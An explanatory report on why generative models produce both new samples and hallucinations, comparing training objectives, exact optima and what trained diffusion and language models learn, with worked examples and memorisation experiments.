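# Hallucination and new samples in generative models: the training objective and what the model learns

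## What are a training objective, a learned model, a hallucination and a new sample?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or other data resembling a collection of examples. The best-known kinds are language models, which write chatbots' answers, and diffusion models, which are now the standard tool for making images and video. Both produce things that are not in their training examples. Some of these are wanted, such as a picture that nobody has drawn before. Others are mistakes, usually called hallucinations, such as a hand with six fingers or a confident answer with a wrong date.

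Engineers build both kinds of model in the same general way. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and change the parameters step by step to reduce a number called the loss, or training objective, on the training examples.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text x gives a probability p̂(x) for the whole text. The loss is the cross-entropy, written L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)] in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). This is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for a text, averaged over texts from the source of the data. A text with probability 1/2 contributes 0.69 to the average, a text with probability 1/1000 contributes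 6.9, and a text with probability zero makes the loss infinite. The formula has no term for whether a text is true, and the training text has no labels that mark statements as true or false, a point also made in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for lay readers.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε to give √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε, where a lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and estimates the noise as ε̂. The standard loss is the average of the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. *Understanding Hallucinations in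 Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 steps in its experiments.

The same network is also a denoiser, because subtracting the estimated noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean image. Dividing ε̂ by −√(1−a) gives the score function, the direction that increases the noisy image's probability fastest. Given the noisy image and the noise level, any one of the noise estimate, the clean-image estimate and the score can be used to compute the other two.

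Neither loss can normally reach zero. Half a sentence has many reasonable continuations, so a language model does best by spreading its probability over them in proportion to how often each occurs. A noisy image could have come from many clean ones, so the best estimate under squared error is an average of them. This average depends on whether it includes all the images the source could supply or only the ones in the training set.

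### The aim, the two optima and the learned model

"The model was trained to do this" can mean four different things, which a toy example with three training images can distinguish. The images show a red circle, a red square and a blue circle. Suppose they come from a world with equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, so blue squares exist but happen to be missing from the training images. Each image is treated as a single item with a probability, and the loss is cross-entropy.

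The designers want well-drawn coloured shapes, including ones they have not supplied, but no formula contains this aim. The population optimum is the function that would minimise the loss if the whole source were available. Here it gives each of the four pictures a probability of 1/4. The empirical optimum is the function that minimises the loss on the training images alone, with no limit on the kind of function. It gives a probability of 1/3 to each training image and 0 to the blue square. The learned model is the function that a particular network computes after a particular training run.

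Suppose a network has learned to treat colour and shape as independent properties. Two thirds of the training images are red and two thirds are circles, so it generates a red circle 4/9 of the time and a blue square 1/9 of the time.

| | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Loss on training images | Loss on the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population optimum | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
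| Empirical optimum | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.10 | infinite |
| Learned model (colour and shape separate) | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1.27 | 1.50 |

The learned model does worse than the empirical optimum on its training images but far better on images outside the training set. If training had reached that optimum, the model would have been useless for generating new images.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, call it "fundamentally detrimental" for a diffusion model to reach the exact minimum of its loss on the training set, because sampling from it would then give near-copies of the training images. They describe the training loss as at best an indirect proxy for sample quality. Kalai and colleagues describe two language models that would never err if the training text had no errors. One repeats random training documents,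 as the empirical optimum does. The other matches the source exactly, as the population optimum does, but would need a prohibitive amount of data. Actual language models do neither, and they make errors.

Different explanations of hallucination rely on different gaps. If the source contains falsehoods, as the web does, the population optimum repeats them, and more data of the same kind will not help. The gap in this case is between the designers' aim and the loss. Explanations based on exam-style grading of chatbots rely on the same kind of gap, with the grade in place of the loss. Explanations based on missing facts rely on the gap between the source and the finite sample. For example, a person's birthday may be well known but appear in no training text.

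Most work on image models concerns the difference between the empirical optimum and the learned model. Marion and Wu sort the proposed reasons for it into the network's limited capacity, the course of the optimisation, and the architecture. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture or training method to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

### Two senses of hallucination

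For image models, Aithal and colleagues define a hallucination as a sample outside the support of the real data distribution. The support is the set of things the source could produce. If q(x) is the probability density of the source at x, the hallucinations are the x with q(x) < ε, where the threshold ε is zero or vanishingly small. A nonzero threshold is needed because some distributions, such as the bell curve, never reach zero. Another name for such an output is an off-support sample.

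The definition is precise but hard to apply to photographs, because nobody can compute q for them. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) states that image hallucinations have no formal definition and that finding them relies strictly on human perception. This is overstated, since the formula above is a formal definition, but it fairly describes practice outside toy datasets.

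Whether a generated image is off-support can depend on the choice of source. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats a six-fingered hand as a conflict with real-world knowledge when the training data contain no such hand. Some people do have six fingers on one hand, so the image is rare for a source that covers all human hands, but off-support for a source that supplies only five-fingered hands.

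For language models, "hallucination" usually means a factual hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as true. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace its use from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original, to summarisation, where it includes true statements that the document does not support. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher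 who works on general question answering may call it correct. They conclude that every use of the word assumes a reference world against which someone judges the claims, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. That seems right, and it applies to pictures as well as sentences.

The two senses coincide in a mathematical framework from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which Das and Srivastava (2026) use in *Innovation*. The framework defines a fact as any statement that the source could produce, so a falsehood is an off-support sample by definition. Outside the framework, the two senses can differ. A popular misconception is false but well within the support of the web, and a true sentence that no one would ever write lies outside it.

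### The blue square

The blue square that the model draws one time in nine is a valid new sample in the world described above, where all four combinations exist. If the pictures instead showed pieces from a toy set in which every blue piece is round, the same blue square would be a hallucination, even though the three training images and the network would be unchanged.

The training data alone cannot establish which world is the real one. Das and Srivastava make the general point that many different sources could have produced the same training data, so the data alone do not reveal how much a model hallucinates. More data rule out some of these sources, but not all. If a thousand training images include no blue square, blue squares almost certainly don't make up a quarter of the images in the real world. But they could make up one in ten thousand, because a set of a thousand images would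 then miss them about nine times in ten.

The training data don't determine what the model draws here, so the result depends on the model's inductive bias. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, asked almost the same question: will a model trained on red and yellow spheres and red cubes produce yellow cubes? They tested two older families of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. When the training set contained about 20 combinations of features, the models reproduced those combinations. When it contained about 80, they generated new ones.

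In the same study, models trained only on images with exactly six dots drew images with anywhere from four to nine. If the rule is six dots, most people would call the other counts errors, but they are also departures from the training set, made without any example to copy. The experimenters could tell welcome departures from unwelcome ones only because they had designed the data themselves.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran a similar test on diffusion models, with shape, colour and size as the features and a code that specified which combination to draw. The models were trained on four of the eight combinations and learned to draw the missing ones in order of distance from the training set. Combinations that differed from a training combination in one feature appeared around the 20th pass through the data, and the one that differed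 in two features appeared around the 40th. With a different set of four training combinations, in which the code for "small" occurred only with a triangle, the model drew small triangles when the experimenters requested small circles. The training images were consistent with both readings of the code, and the model learned the wrong one. These are small synthetic tasks, and the researchers warn against applying the findings directly to large models.

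### Novelty and fidelity

A blue square that exists in the world is good in two separate respects, which Marion and Wu call novelty and fidelity. Novelty means not being a copy of a training example. Fidelity is how well the generated samples match the true source, in quality and in distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that outputs copies has high fidelity but no novelty. People informally say that a generative model generalises when it has both.

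Bhosale and colleagues turn this into a partition of all possible outputs. An output is hallucinated if it has negligible density under the true distribution. Among the remaining outputs, those within a set distance of some training example count as memorised, and the rest as generalised. Checking for a near-copy requires only the training set and a distance measure, but telling a generalised sample from a hallucinated one requires the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. Because every output falls in exactly one class, a method that reduces the share of hallucinated outputs must increase the share of the other two classes combined, and some or all of that increase may be in memorised outputs.

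### The claim and its rival

This report examines the claim that new samples and hallucinations both come from what the network learned, and that neither follows from minimising the loss. The claim is strongest for diffusion models. If the exact minimiser of the loss on the training set produces only near-copies of the training examples, then any other sample from a trained network, good or bad, arises because the network differs from that minimiser. Aithal and colleagues found one such difference in toy data. The network had learned a smoothed version of the true score function, and the smoothing produced samples in regions where the source distribution has none.

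The rival claim comes mainly from work on language models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call hallucination "an unintended outcome of training objectives and evaluation incentives". They argue that training a model to predict the next word creates statistical pressure towards falsehoods even when the training text contains none, and that tests then reward guessing by giving no credit for "I don't know".

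The part of that argument about next-word training conflicts with the claim less than the wording suggests. Kalai and colleagues grant that a perfect predictor, trained on infinite error-free data, would state no falsehoods. Their argument is about learned models, specifically the whole class of models that match the probabilities of the source fairly well after seeing a finite part of it, rather than the quirks of one network. Whether to blame the loss for what those models have in common is partly a question of terminology.

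When a grading scheme scores a wrong answer no lower than an abstention, a system that maximises its expected score gains nothing by abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. Even a network that reached this optimum exactly would still produce falsehoods.

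## What would a model that met its training objective exactly produce?

For a diffusion model, a short calculation gives the function that minimises the training loss exactly. The calculation is simplest when noise is added to a training image x without rescaling the image, giving z = x + σε, where ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. Dividing the earlier mixture √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε by √a gives this form, with σ² = (1−a)/a.

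### The best denoiser for a finite training set

The noisy versions of a training image follow a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) of width σ, centred on that image. With N training images x₁, x₂, …, x_N, the noisy images as a whole therefore follow a mixture of N equal Gaussians, one for each training image.

Let D(z) be the denoiser's estimate of the clean image behind z. The loss at z is the sum of the squared errors ‖D(z) − xᵢ‖² over the training images, each weighted by the density of that image's Gaussian at z. With no limit on the kind of function, D can take the best value at each z independently of its values elsewhere. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero shows that this value is a weighted average of the training images:

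D(z) = Σᵢ wᵢ(z)·xᵢ, where wᵢ(z) = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

*The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) gives the denoiser in this form. By Bayes' rule, wᵢ(z) is the posterior probability that z came from xᵢ, if every training image was equally likely beforehand. The empirical score is then (D(z) − z)/σ², which points from the noisy image towards the weighted average. This link between score and denoiser is called Tweedie's formula. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, describe this score as a set of pulls, in which each training image attracts the noisy one with a weight that depends on its distance.

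The weights become very unequal as the noise falls. Suppose one training image is slightly closer to z than another, so their squared distances differ by 1. The closer image has 1.6 times the weight of the other at σ = 1, and about 270,000 times the weight at σ = 0.2. The denoiser therefore returns a blur of many training images at high noise and a nearly exact copy of one at low noise.

Generation moves z towards D(z) while σ falls. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) describe the feedback this creates. A sample that happens to lie nearer to one training image gives that image more weight, which moves the sample closer and raises the weight again, until one image has nearly all the weight. They also give a more general reason why the process must end in copies. Following the exact score reverses the noising process exactly, and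 the noising process started from the training set, so the reversal ends on each training image with probability 1/N.

### Two training points

The smallest interesting training set has two numbers, −1 and +1. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) works out this case as a one-dimensional diffusion model. The weight of +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2z/σ²)), and the weight of −1 is 1 minus that. The weighted average of the two numbers simplifies to D(z) = tanh(z/σ²), where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1.

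For z = 0.1, slightly to the right of the middle, the two weights at σ = 1 are 0.55 and 0.45, and the denoiser returns about 0.10. At σ = 0.2 the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and it returns 0.99, because with so little noise the same input is very unlikely to have come from −1.

The next table shows the path of a sample that is at 0.1 when σ = 1. The sampler adds no new noise.

| Noise level σ | Position z | Weight of +1 | Denoiser's output |
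|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When z is close to zero, the denoiser's output, tanh(z/σ²), is roughly z/σ². If σ is above 1, this output is closer to zero than z is, so the denoiser moves the sample towards zero. If σ is below 1, the output is further from zero than z is, and the sample moves outwards. A sample at −0.1 ends at −1 by the same arithmetic. Only a sample at exactly zero would stay where it is.

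As with the blue square, whether 0.99 is a good answer depends on the source. If the source supplies only −1 and +1, 0.99 is right. But if the source supplies every number between −1 and +1 equally often, and the training set happens to contain only the two ends, the population optimum at z = 0.1 and σ = 0.2 returns 0.10.

The abrupt switch arises because training examples are points with no width. *Score Shocks* (2026) gives the exact score for two bell curves instead of two points. The score still contains a tanh, but the variance of the curves adds to the variance of the noise, which limits how steep the S-shape can become. For curves with standard deviation 0.5 centred on −1 and +1, the tanh at z = 0.1 never rises above 0.38, even without noise.

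### From the formula to actual images

In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) generated images with the exact formula and got replicas of training images. They then trained EDM, a widely used image diffusion model, on the 50,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. None of 10,000 generated images was a copy. When they cut the training set to 1,000 images and trained for much longer, over 90% of the generated images were copies. The exact optimum therefore describes some real networks fairly well, but not the ones people normally use.

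A model can reach a low training loss without copying its training images. In many dimensions, a noisy image can almost always be matched to the training image it came from, so the smallest possible loss is close to zero. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, studied a mathematical model of very wide networks, with about as many training examples as dimensions. They found a phase of training in which the loss vanishes but the samples are not copies. In this phase, the learned function fits the noisy training images through narrow bumps around each example, and the paths that lead to generated samples miss the bumps. The samples are not usefully novel, because outside the bumps the function degrades to the score of pure noise. Copying appears only in a later phase, when the function approaches the exact minimiser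 everywhere.

### How much data would prevent copying

With enough examples, the empirical optimum should approach the population optimum, and copying should stop mattering. In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) calculated how many examples that takes. They assumed the exact empirical score and found the point in generation, which they call the collapse, after which a sample is headed for one training example. Before the collapse, the noised training set and the noised source have practically the same distribution, and the sample is not tied to any single example.

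The argument is a comparison of volumes. In d dimensions, the noisy versions of one example lie close to a sphere around it, whose radius grows with the noise. At low noise, the n spheres are separate and cover only a tiny part of the region the noised source occupies, but at high noise they overlap and cover all of it. The collapse happens at the noise level where the total volume of the n spheres equals the volume of the source's region. These volumes change exponentially with d, so the number of examples has to grow exponentially with d to keep the collapse from happening early.

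For a source made of two Gaussian clusters with unit variance, their formula puts the collapse at a = 1 − n^(−2/d), where a is the image's share in the mixture √a·x₀ + √(1−a)·ε. For 50,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072 and the formula gives a = 0.007, so the sample's destination is settled while it is still over 99% noise. Delaying the collapse until a = 1/2 would require 2^1536 images, a number with 463 digits.

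The pixels of real photographs vary together in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and photographs do not form Gaussian clusters. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) studies data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface inside the full space. The number of examples required then grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface. This number is much smaller than for data that fill the whole space, but it is still very large unless the surface has very few dimensions.

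Even with an exponentially large training set, the exact process still ends on a training example if it runs until no noise is left. The extra data delay this collapse until the sample is already a fair draw from the source, and stopping slightly early would give a new image.

Biroli and colleagues tested the predicted time of collapse on networks trained with 200 photographs from LSUN and 2,000 from ImageNet, two large image collections. They had to keep the training sets this small because with more images their networks could not represent the sharp changes in the exact score at low noise. They stopped generation partway, made two copies of the unfinished image, and completed each with different random noise. If both copies ended on the same training image, the collapse had already happened. The measured collapse times agreed well with the theory.

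### Discrete data

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi et al., 2026) derives the exact optimum for diffusion models that work on tokens instead of continuous pixel values. In the uniform version, each token keeps its value with probability α and otherwise receives a random one of K possible values. The optimal denoiser again weights whole training examples by their posterior probability. The distance is now the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ, and each additional mismatch divides an example's weight by 1 + αK/(1−α). For K = 8, this factor is 1.9 at α = 0.1, 9 at α = 0.5 and 73 at α = 0.9, so the nearest training example receives nearly all the weight as the noise disappears.

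They prove that finer steps can make the probability of generating anything outside the training set arbitrarily small. They also ran the exact formula, with no trained network, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in greyscale with 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels. In each of the 600 runs, more than 98.8% of the tokens matched the closest training image. At 8 levels, an average of 99.54% matched, which leaves about 5 of 1,024 pixels different. They attribute these differences to the coarse schedule of 40 steps.

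The data requirement carries over too. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) analyses strings of binary variables from two classes and finds that the number of examples needed to avoid the collapse grows exponentially with the length of the string. If each variable has its class's typical value 90% of the time, strings of length 1,000 require about 10¹⁴¹ examples. A training set of that size would cover nearly everything the source normally produces, leaving little new to generate.

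Masked diffusion, the other common version, hides tokens instead of scrambling them. A model that met its objective exactly would select the training examples that agree with every visible token and give them equal weight. If the program reveals one token at a time, at least one training example always matches the visible tokens, so the finished sample is an exact copy of one. Bechara and colleagues point out that this guarantee fails when the program reveals several tokens at once and draws each independently.

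The three training pictures from the toy example, a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, show how this happens. With everything hidden, the lookup gives blue and square a probability of 1/3 each. A program that reveals the colour first and then the shape never draws a blue square, because the only blue training picture is a circle. If the program draws both at once, it produces a blue square one time in nine. The network that treats colour and shape as independent produces blue squares equally often, but here the function is the exact optimum and the novelty comes from the sampling procedure. The claim that all novelty comes from what a network learned therefore assumes a sampler that follows the optimum faithfully.

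### Language models

Ordinary language models predict each token from the tokens before it, called the prefix. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) rewrites the training loss by grouping every occurrence of the same prefix in the training text. The loss then splits into two parts. One is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the continuations are and which no model can reduce. The other measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the observed frequencies, and it is zero only if the two are equal after every prefix.

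One of Thrampoulidis's examples is the prefix "She is excellent at her role as a". Suppose it occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "doctor" six times, "lawyer" three times and "reviewer" once. The empirical optimum gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every other word zero. The average loss after this prefix is 0.90, the lowest possible.

Most long prefixes occur only once in the training text, so a model that met its objective exactly would continue each of them with the one token that followed it. If it started from an empty prefix and sampled every token from the next-token frequencies in that text, it would reproduce a random training document word for word. Kalai and colleagues describe this document-repeating model, which is the counterpart of the diffusion model that only copies its training data.

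An actual network can approach this optimum but not reach it. Its last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero for every token. Thrampoulidis shows that, under certain conditions on the data, the loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum only as the network's weights grow without limit. In that analysis, only the final layer changes. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reaches the same conclusion when the network's internal representations of the prefixes can also change.

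A larger difference from image models is that the next-token loss covers only prefixes that occur in the training text. After any other prefix, the empirical frequency of each next token is zero divided by zero, so the model can assign any probabilities without changing its training loss. The diffusion loss determines the best output for every possible input, because Gaussian noise can turn any training image into any noisy image, however improbably.

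If the toy pictures are two-word texts, the training set determines what follows "red" (half "circle", half "square") and "blue" (always "circle"). No training text begins with "green", so a model can continue "green" with either "circle" or "square" and still have the minimum loss of 1.10. A model with that loss gives "blue square" a probability of zero, because "blue" occurs in the training set and "square" never follows it.

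Chatbot users constantly type prefixes that weren't in the training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ of them. Most of the possible sequences are nonsense, but an ordinary question with a name and a few details is often unique.

A model that only counts therefore needs an extra rule for prefixes that are missing from its corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a model, built on more than a trillion tokens, that drops tokens from the beginning of such a prefix until the rest occurs in the corpus, then uses the frequencies of the tokens that follow it. This rule is sensible, but the training loss does not determine it. For an unseen question about where someone was born, the rule might keep only "was born in" and supply a place from other people's biographies. Another rule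 with the same training loss could supply "an unknown place" instead.

A trained network's architecture and training also give it some rule for unseen prefixes, though no one writes that rule down. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, go further and argue that even models with the same loss on new test data can behave very differently, for example in how they extend a rule to prompts unlike the training text. Test data from the same source as the training text contain few or no such prompts, so a model's behaviour on them hardly affects its test loss.

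## Why does training stop short of copying the training data?

Gu and colleagues trained EDM on 50,000 photographs with a loss whose exact minimiser produces only copies, yet the trained network produced none. Engineers can reduce copying with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For a network trained on 1,000 images, a strong penalty cut the share of copies from 92% to 14%. But standard recipes for image diffusion models set this penalty to zero, so it doesn't explain why these models usually don't copy. Researchers have proposed instead that the network is too small for the dataset, that its training steps are too large for it to settle at the exact minimum, or that training ends too early.

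### Too little capacity

To match the empirical score at low noise, a network has to distinguish every training image, and one with a limited number of parameters can presumably do this for only a limited number of images. Gu and colleagues measured this limit as the largest dataset for which at least 90% of generated images are copies. On CIFAR-10, it was about 1,000 images for their standard network and about 5,000 for one 2.5 times as wide. Using smaller images also raised the limit, which reached about 8,000 for the standard network at 8 by 8 pixels. Adding layers raised the limit at first and then lowered it.

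By a simple count, the wide network had enough parameters to store 5,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. It had 219 million parameters, while the images contain only 15 million numbers.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by limited capacity alone. They gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own arbitrary label and supplied the labels during both training and generation. Within 12,000 passes through the data, over 65% of the generated images were copies. The same network without labels produced no copies in that time. The labels require an extra layer, which adds some capacity, but a small number of labels also had a large effect. With 5,000 training images, 1,000 random labels raised the share of copies from about 10% to over 90%.

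A more likely reason is that labels make the optimal denoiser a simpler function. Without labels, it must switch abruptly from one training image to another as the noisy input changes. When each image has its own label, the best output is the image with that label, whatever the noisy input. If this is the reason, the main obstacle to copying is the abruptness of the function, not the number of images. The other two explanations both start from this abruptness.

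### Learning rates too large for a sharp minimum

The learning rate sets the size of the steps that training takes in changing the weights. Close to a minimum, the loss as a function of one weight w is approximately ½hw², where h is the curvature. A step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. With η = 0.1, this threshold is 20, so training can settle where the curvature is 15 but not where it is 25. Minima with high curvature are called sharp.

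In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) apply this limit to the denoising loss. At low noise, the exact optimum is very steep between training points. If the training points are −1 and +1, its slope at the midpoint is 1/σ², which is 25 at σ = 0.2 and 400 at σ = 0.05. For one-dimensional data and a network with one hidden layer, they prove that any minimum flat enough for training to settle in gives a function whose slope changes by only a limited total amount. At low enough noise, the empirical score exceeds that amount if the learning rate is above a certain multiple of σ². Any fixed learning rate is therefore too large for training to settle on the empirical score once σ is small enough. Low noise levels matter most for copying because they are used in the last steps of generation.

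The effect does not depend on the randomness of small-batch training, since the proof also covers steps that use the exact gradient. Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that the effect extends beyond one dimension. But the theorem shows only that the learned score cannot come arbitrarily close to the empirical score. A network can produce copies without coming that close, as Gu and colleagues' networks did when trained on 1,000 images at ordinary learning rates. The theorem also concerns where training can settle if it continues indefinitely, and the training of large image models stops long before that.

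### Too little training time

Copying still disappears as the dataset grows, even when the network and the learning rate are held fixed. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason by studying the course of training. They took celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale, and made training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. On each set they trained a U-Net, a standard type of image-denoising network, with 4 million parameters. Each training step used the average gradient over a batch of up to 512 images.

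They generated 10,000 images at 40 points in each run. They counted copies with the same nearest-neighbour rule as Gu and colleagues, and measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and lower values are better.

FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images. At 190,000 steps, the network trained on 1,024 images produced no copies and had an FID of 35.1. At 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of its images were copies. With 32,768 images, the loss on new faces was still close to the loss on the training faces after 11 million steps.

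By these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying them before it generated good samples. With more images, the network generates good new faces for a period before it starts copying, and this period grows with the dataset.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halved both the training time needed to produce good samples and the time until the first copies appeared, so the dataset size at which the two times are equal hardly changed. They tested only three widths, in networks with 1 to 16 million parameters.

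They do not reject the capacity explanation. Beyond some dataset size, a given network cannot represent the empirical score, so no amount of training will make it produce copies. But that size is hard to measure, because a network that does not copy now may start to with more training. When they trained three and then eight times as long, the smallest dataset that prevented copying grew each time. The limits of 1,000 and 5,000 images that Gu and colleagues found therefore probably reflect the length of training as well as capacity.

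### Repetition and the full-batch control

Copying may simply start once the network has seen each image often enough. The main experiment cannot rule this out, because with batches of 512, a network trained for 300 steps per image in its dataset has seen every image about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the dataset.

Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether repetition causes copying by using the whole dataset as the batch, for sets of 128 to 512 faces. After any given number of steps, every network had therefore trained on each of its images the same number of times. The step at which copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, whereas it would have been the same for all the networks if repetition were the cause. The range of sizes is narrow, but they found the same proportionality with full batches on artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, with up to 4,096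 examples.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) give a reason that fits this result. The loss is an average over n training images, so each image's loss has weight 1/n. A change to the denoiser that helps near every image is reinforced by the gradients from all n images, while a change that helps only near one image is reinforced by that image's gradient alone, with weight 1/n. Copying requires the second kind of change for each image, so doubling the dataset doubles the number of training steps needed. Under plain gradient descent, using batches of size B gives the same result on average, because each image appears in a fraction B/n of the batches and supplies 1/B of the gradient in each, for an average weight of 1/n.

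### Smooth parts first

Bonnaire and colleagues made the argument precise for a random-features network, which has one hidden layer with random, fixed weights and learns only the output weights. In this network, gradient descent reduces the error independently along separate directions, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. The error in a direction shrinks in proportion to exp(−λτ), where τ is training time.

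When the network has many more parameters than training examples, and both greatly outnumber the dimensions of the data, the important eigenvalues form two separate groups. The large ones do not depend on n, and their directions contain the smooth part of the score, which the training set shares with the distribution it came from. The small ones correspond to details of individual training examples, and the time needed to learn those details grows in proportion to n.

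Suppose, for illustration, that the eigenvalues are 1 for the smooth part and 1/1000 for the details. At τ = 5, training has removed more than 99% of the error in the smooth part but only 0.5% of the error in the details. The details reach the same accuracy only at τ = 5,000. If training stops between these times, the network has learned the smooth part well and the details at most partly.

Favero and colleagues extend the result to kernel methods, a larger class of models that includes very wide networks whose weights hardly change in training. They describe the difference between the empirical and population scores as narrow features, one around each training example, and show that learning these features takes time of at least order n/σ^ν. The exponent ν is 1 for very wide networks of a common type and 2 for random features, so halving the noise level σ doubles or quadruples the minimum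 time. The sharpest features are therefore the slowest to learn, and according to the learning-rate argument, they are also the ones that large steps cannot reach.

The random-features theory uses data from a single Gaussian. It explains why a network learns the details of individual training examples late, but not how it learns enough about faces to draw a new one.

### The same law in other models

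Favero and colleagues also found the linear law in experiments, independently of Bonnaire and colleagues. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The losses on training images and on new images fell together and then separated, at a time roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest dataset as the losses separated, the network produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4.

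A line fitted to the separation times for sets of up to 2,048 images predicted the time for 16,384 images to within 12%. The law also held for a masked diffusion model trained on up to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, and for Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, further trained on up to 8,192 captioned images.

The number of training steps per image before copying begins varies between experiments. It was about 300 in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiment, but the networks trained on CIFAR-10 began to copy within 16. Those networks were over a hundred times larger and were trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the recent size of the gradient.

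### Sweeps on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 and separately varied the number of images (2,048 to 16,384), the number of parameters (3 to 201 million), the batch size (16 to 128) and the learning rate. They took copying to begin when the training and test losses separated. They judged quality by the smallest distance between the distributions of generated and real images reached before that point.

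| Increase in | Onset of copying, in training steps | Best quality before the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Network size | Earlier | Better |
| Batch size | Earlier, in proportion | Worse |
| Learning rate | Earlier, but less than in proportion | Better |

The first two rows count against any theory in which only the ratio of parameters to images matters. Adding images lowers this ratio and adding parameters raises it. The two changes shift the onset in opposite directions, as such a theory predicts, but both improve the samples.

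The learning-rate result agrees in direction with Wu and colleagues' theorem, but the improvement appears during a period of training that the theorem does not cover. Marion and Wu therefore call for a theory of how the model changes during training, as well as of where training ends.

The batch-size result conflicts with the full-batch control. In these sweeps the onset comes after a fixed number of passes through the data, as the repetition hypothesis predicts. If this pattern held up to full batches, the onset would not depend on dataset size, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that it did. Favero and colleagues also found the onset essentially unchanged between small and full batches under plain gradient descent. The optimiser may account for part of the difference. Marion and Wu used Adam, whose rescaling makes noisy gradients from small batches less effective per step. But Bonnaire and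 colleagues also found the linear law on artificial data with full batches under Adam, so the inverse relation to batch size must stop holding at some batch size above 128.

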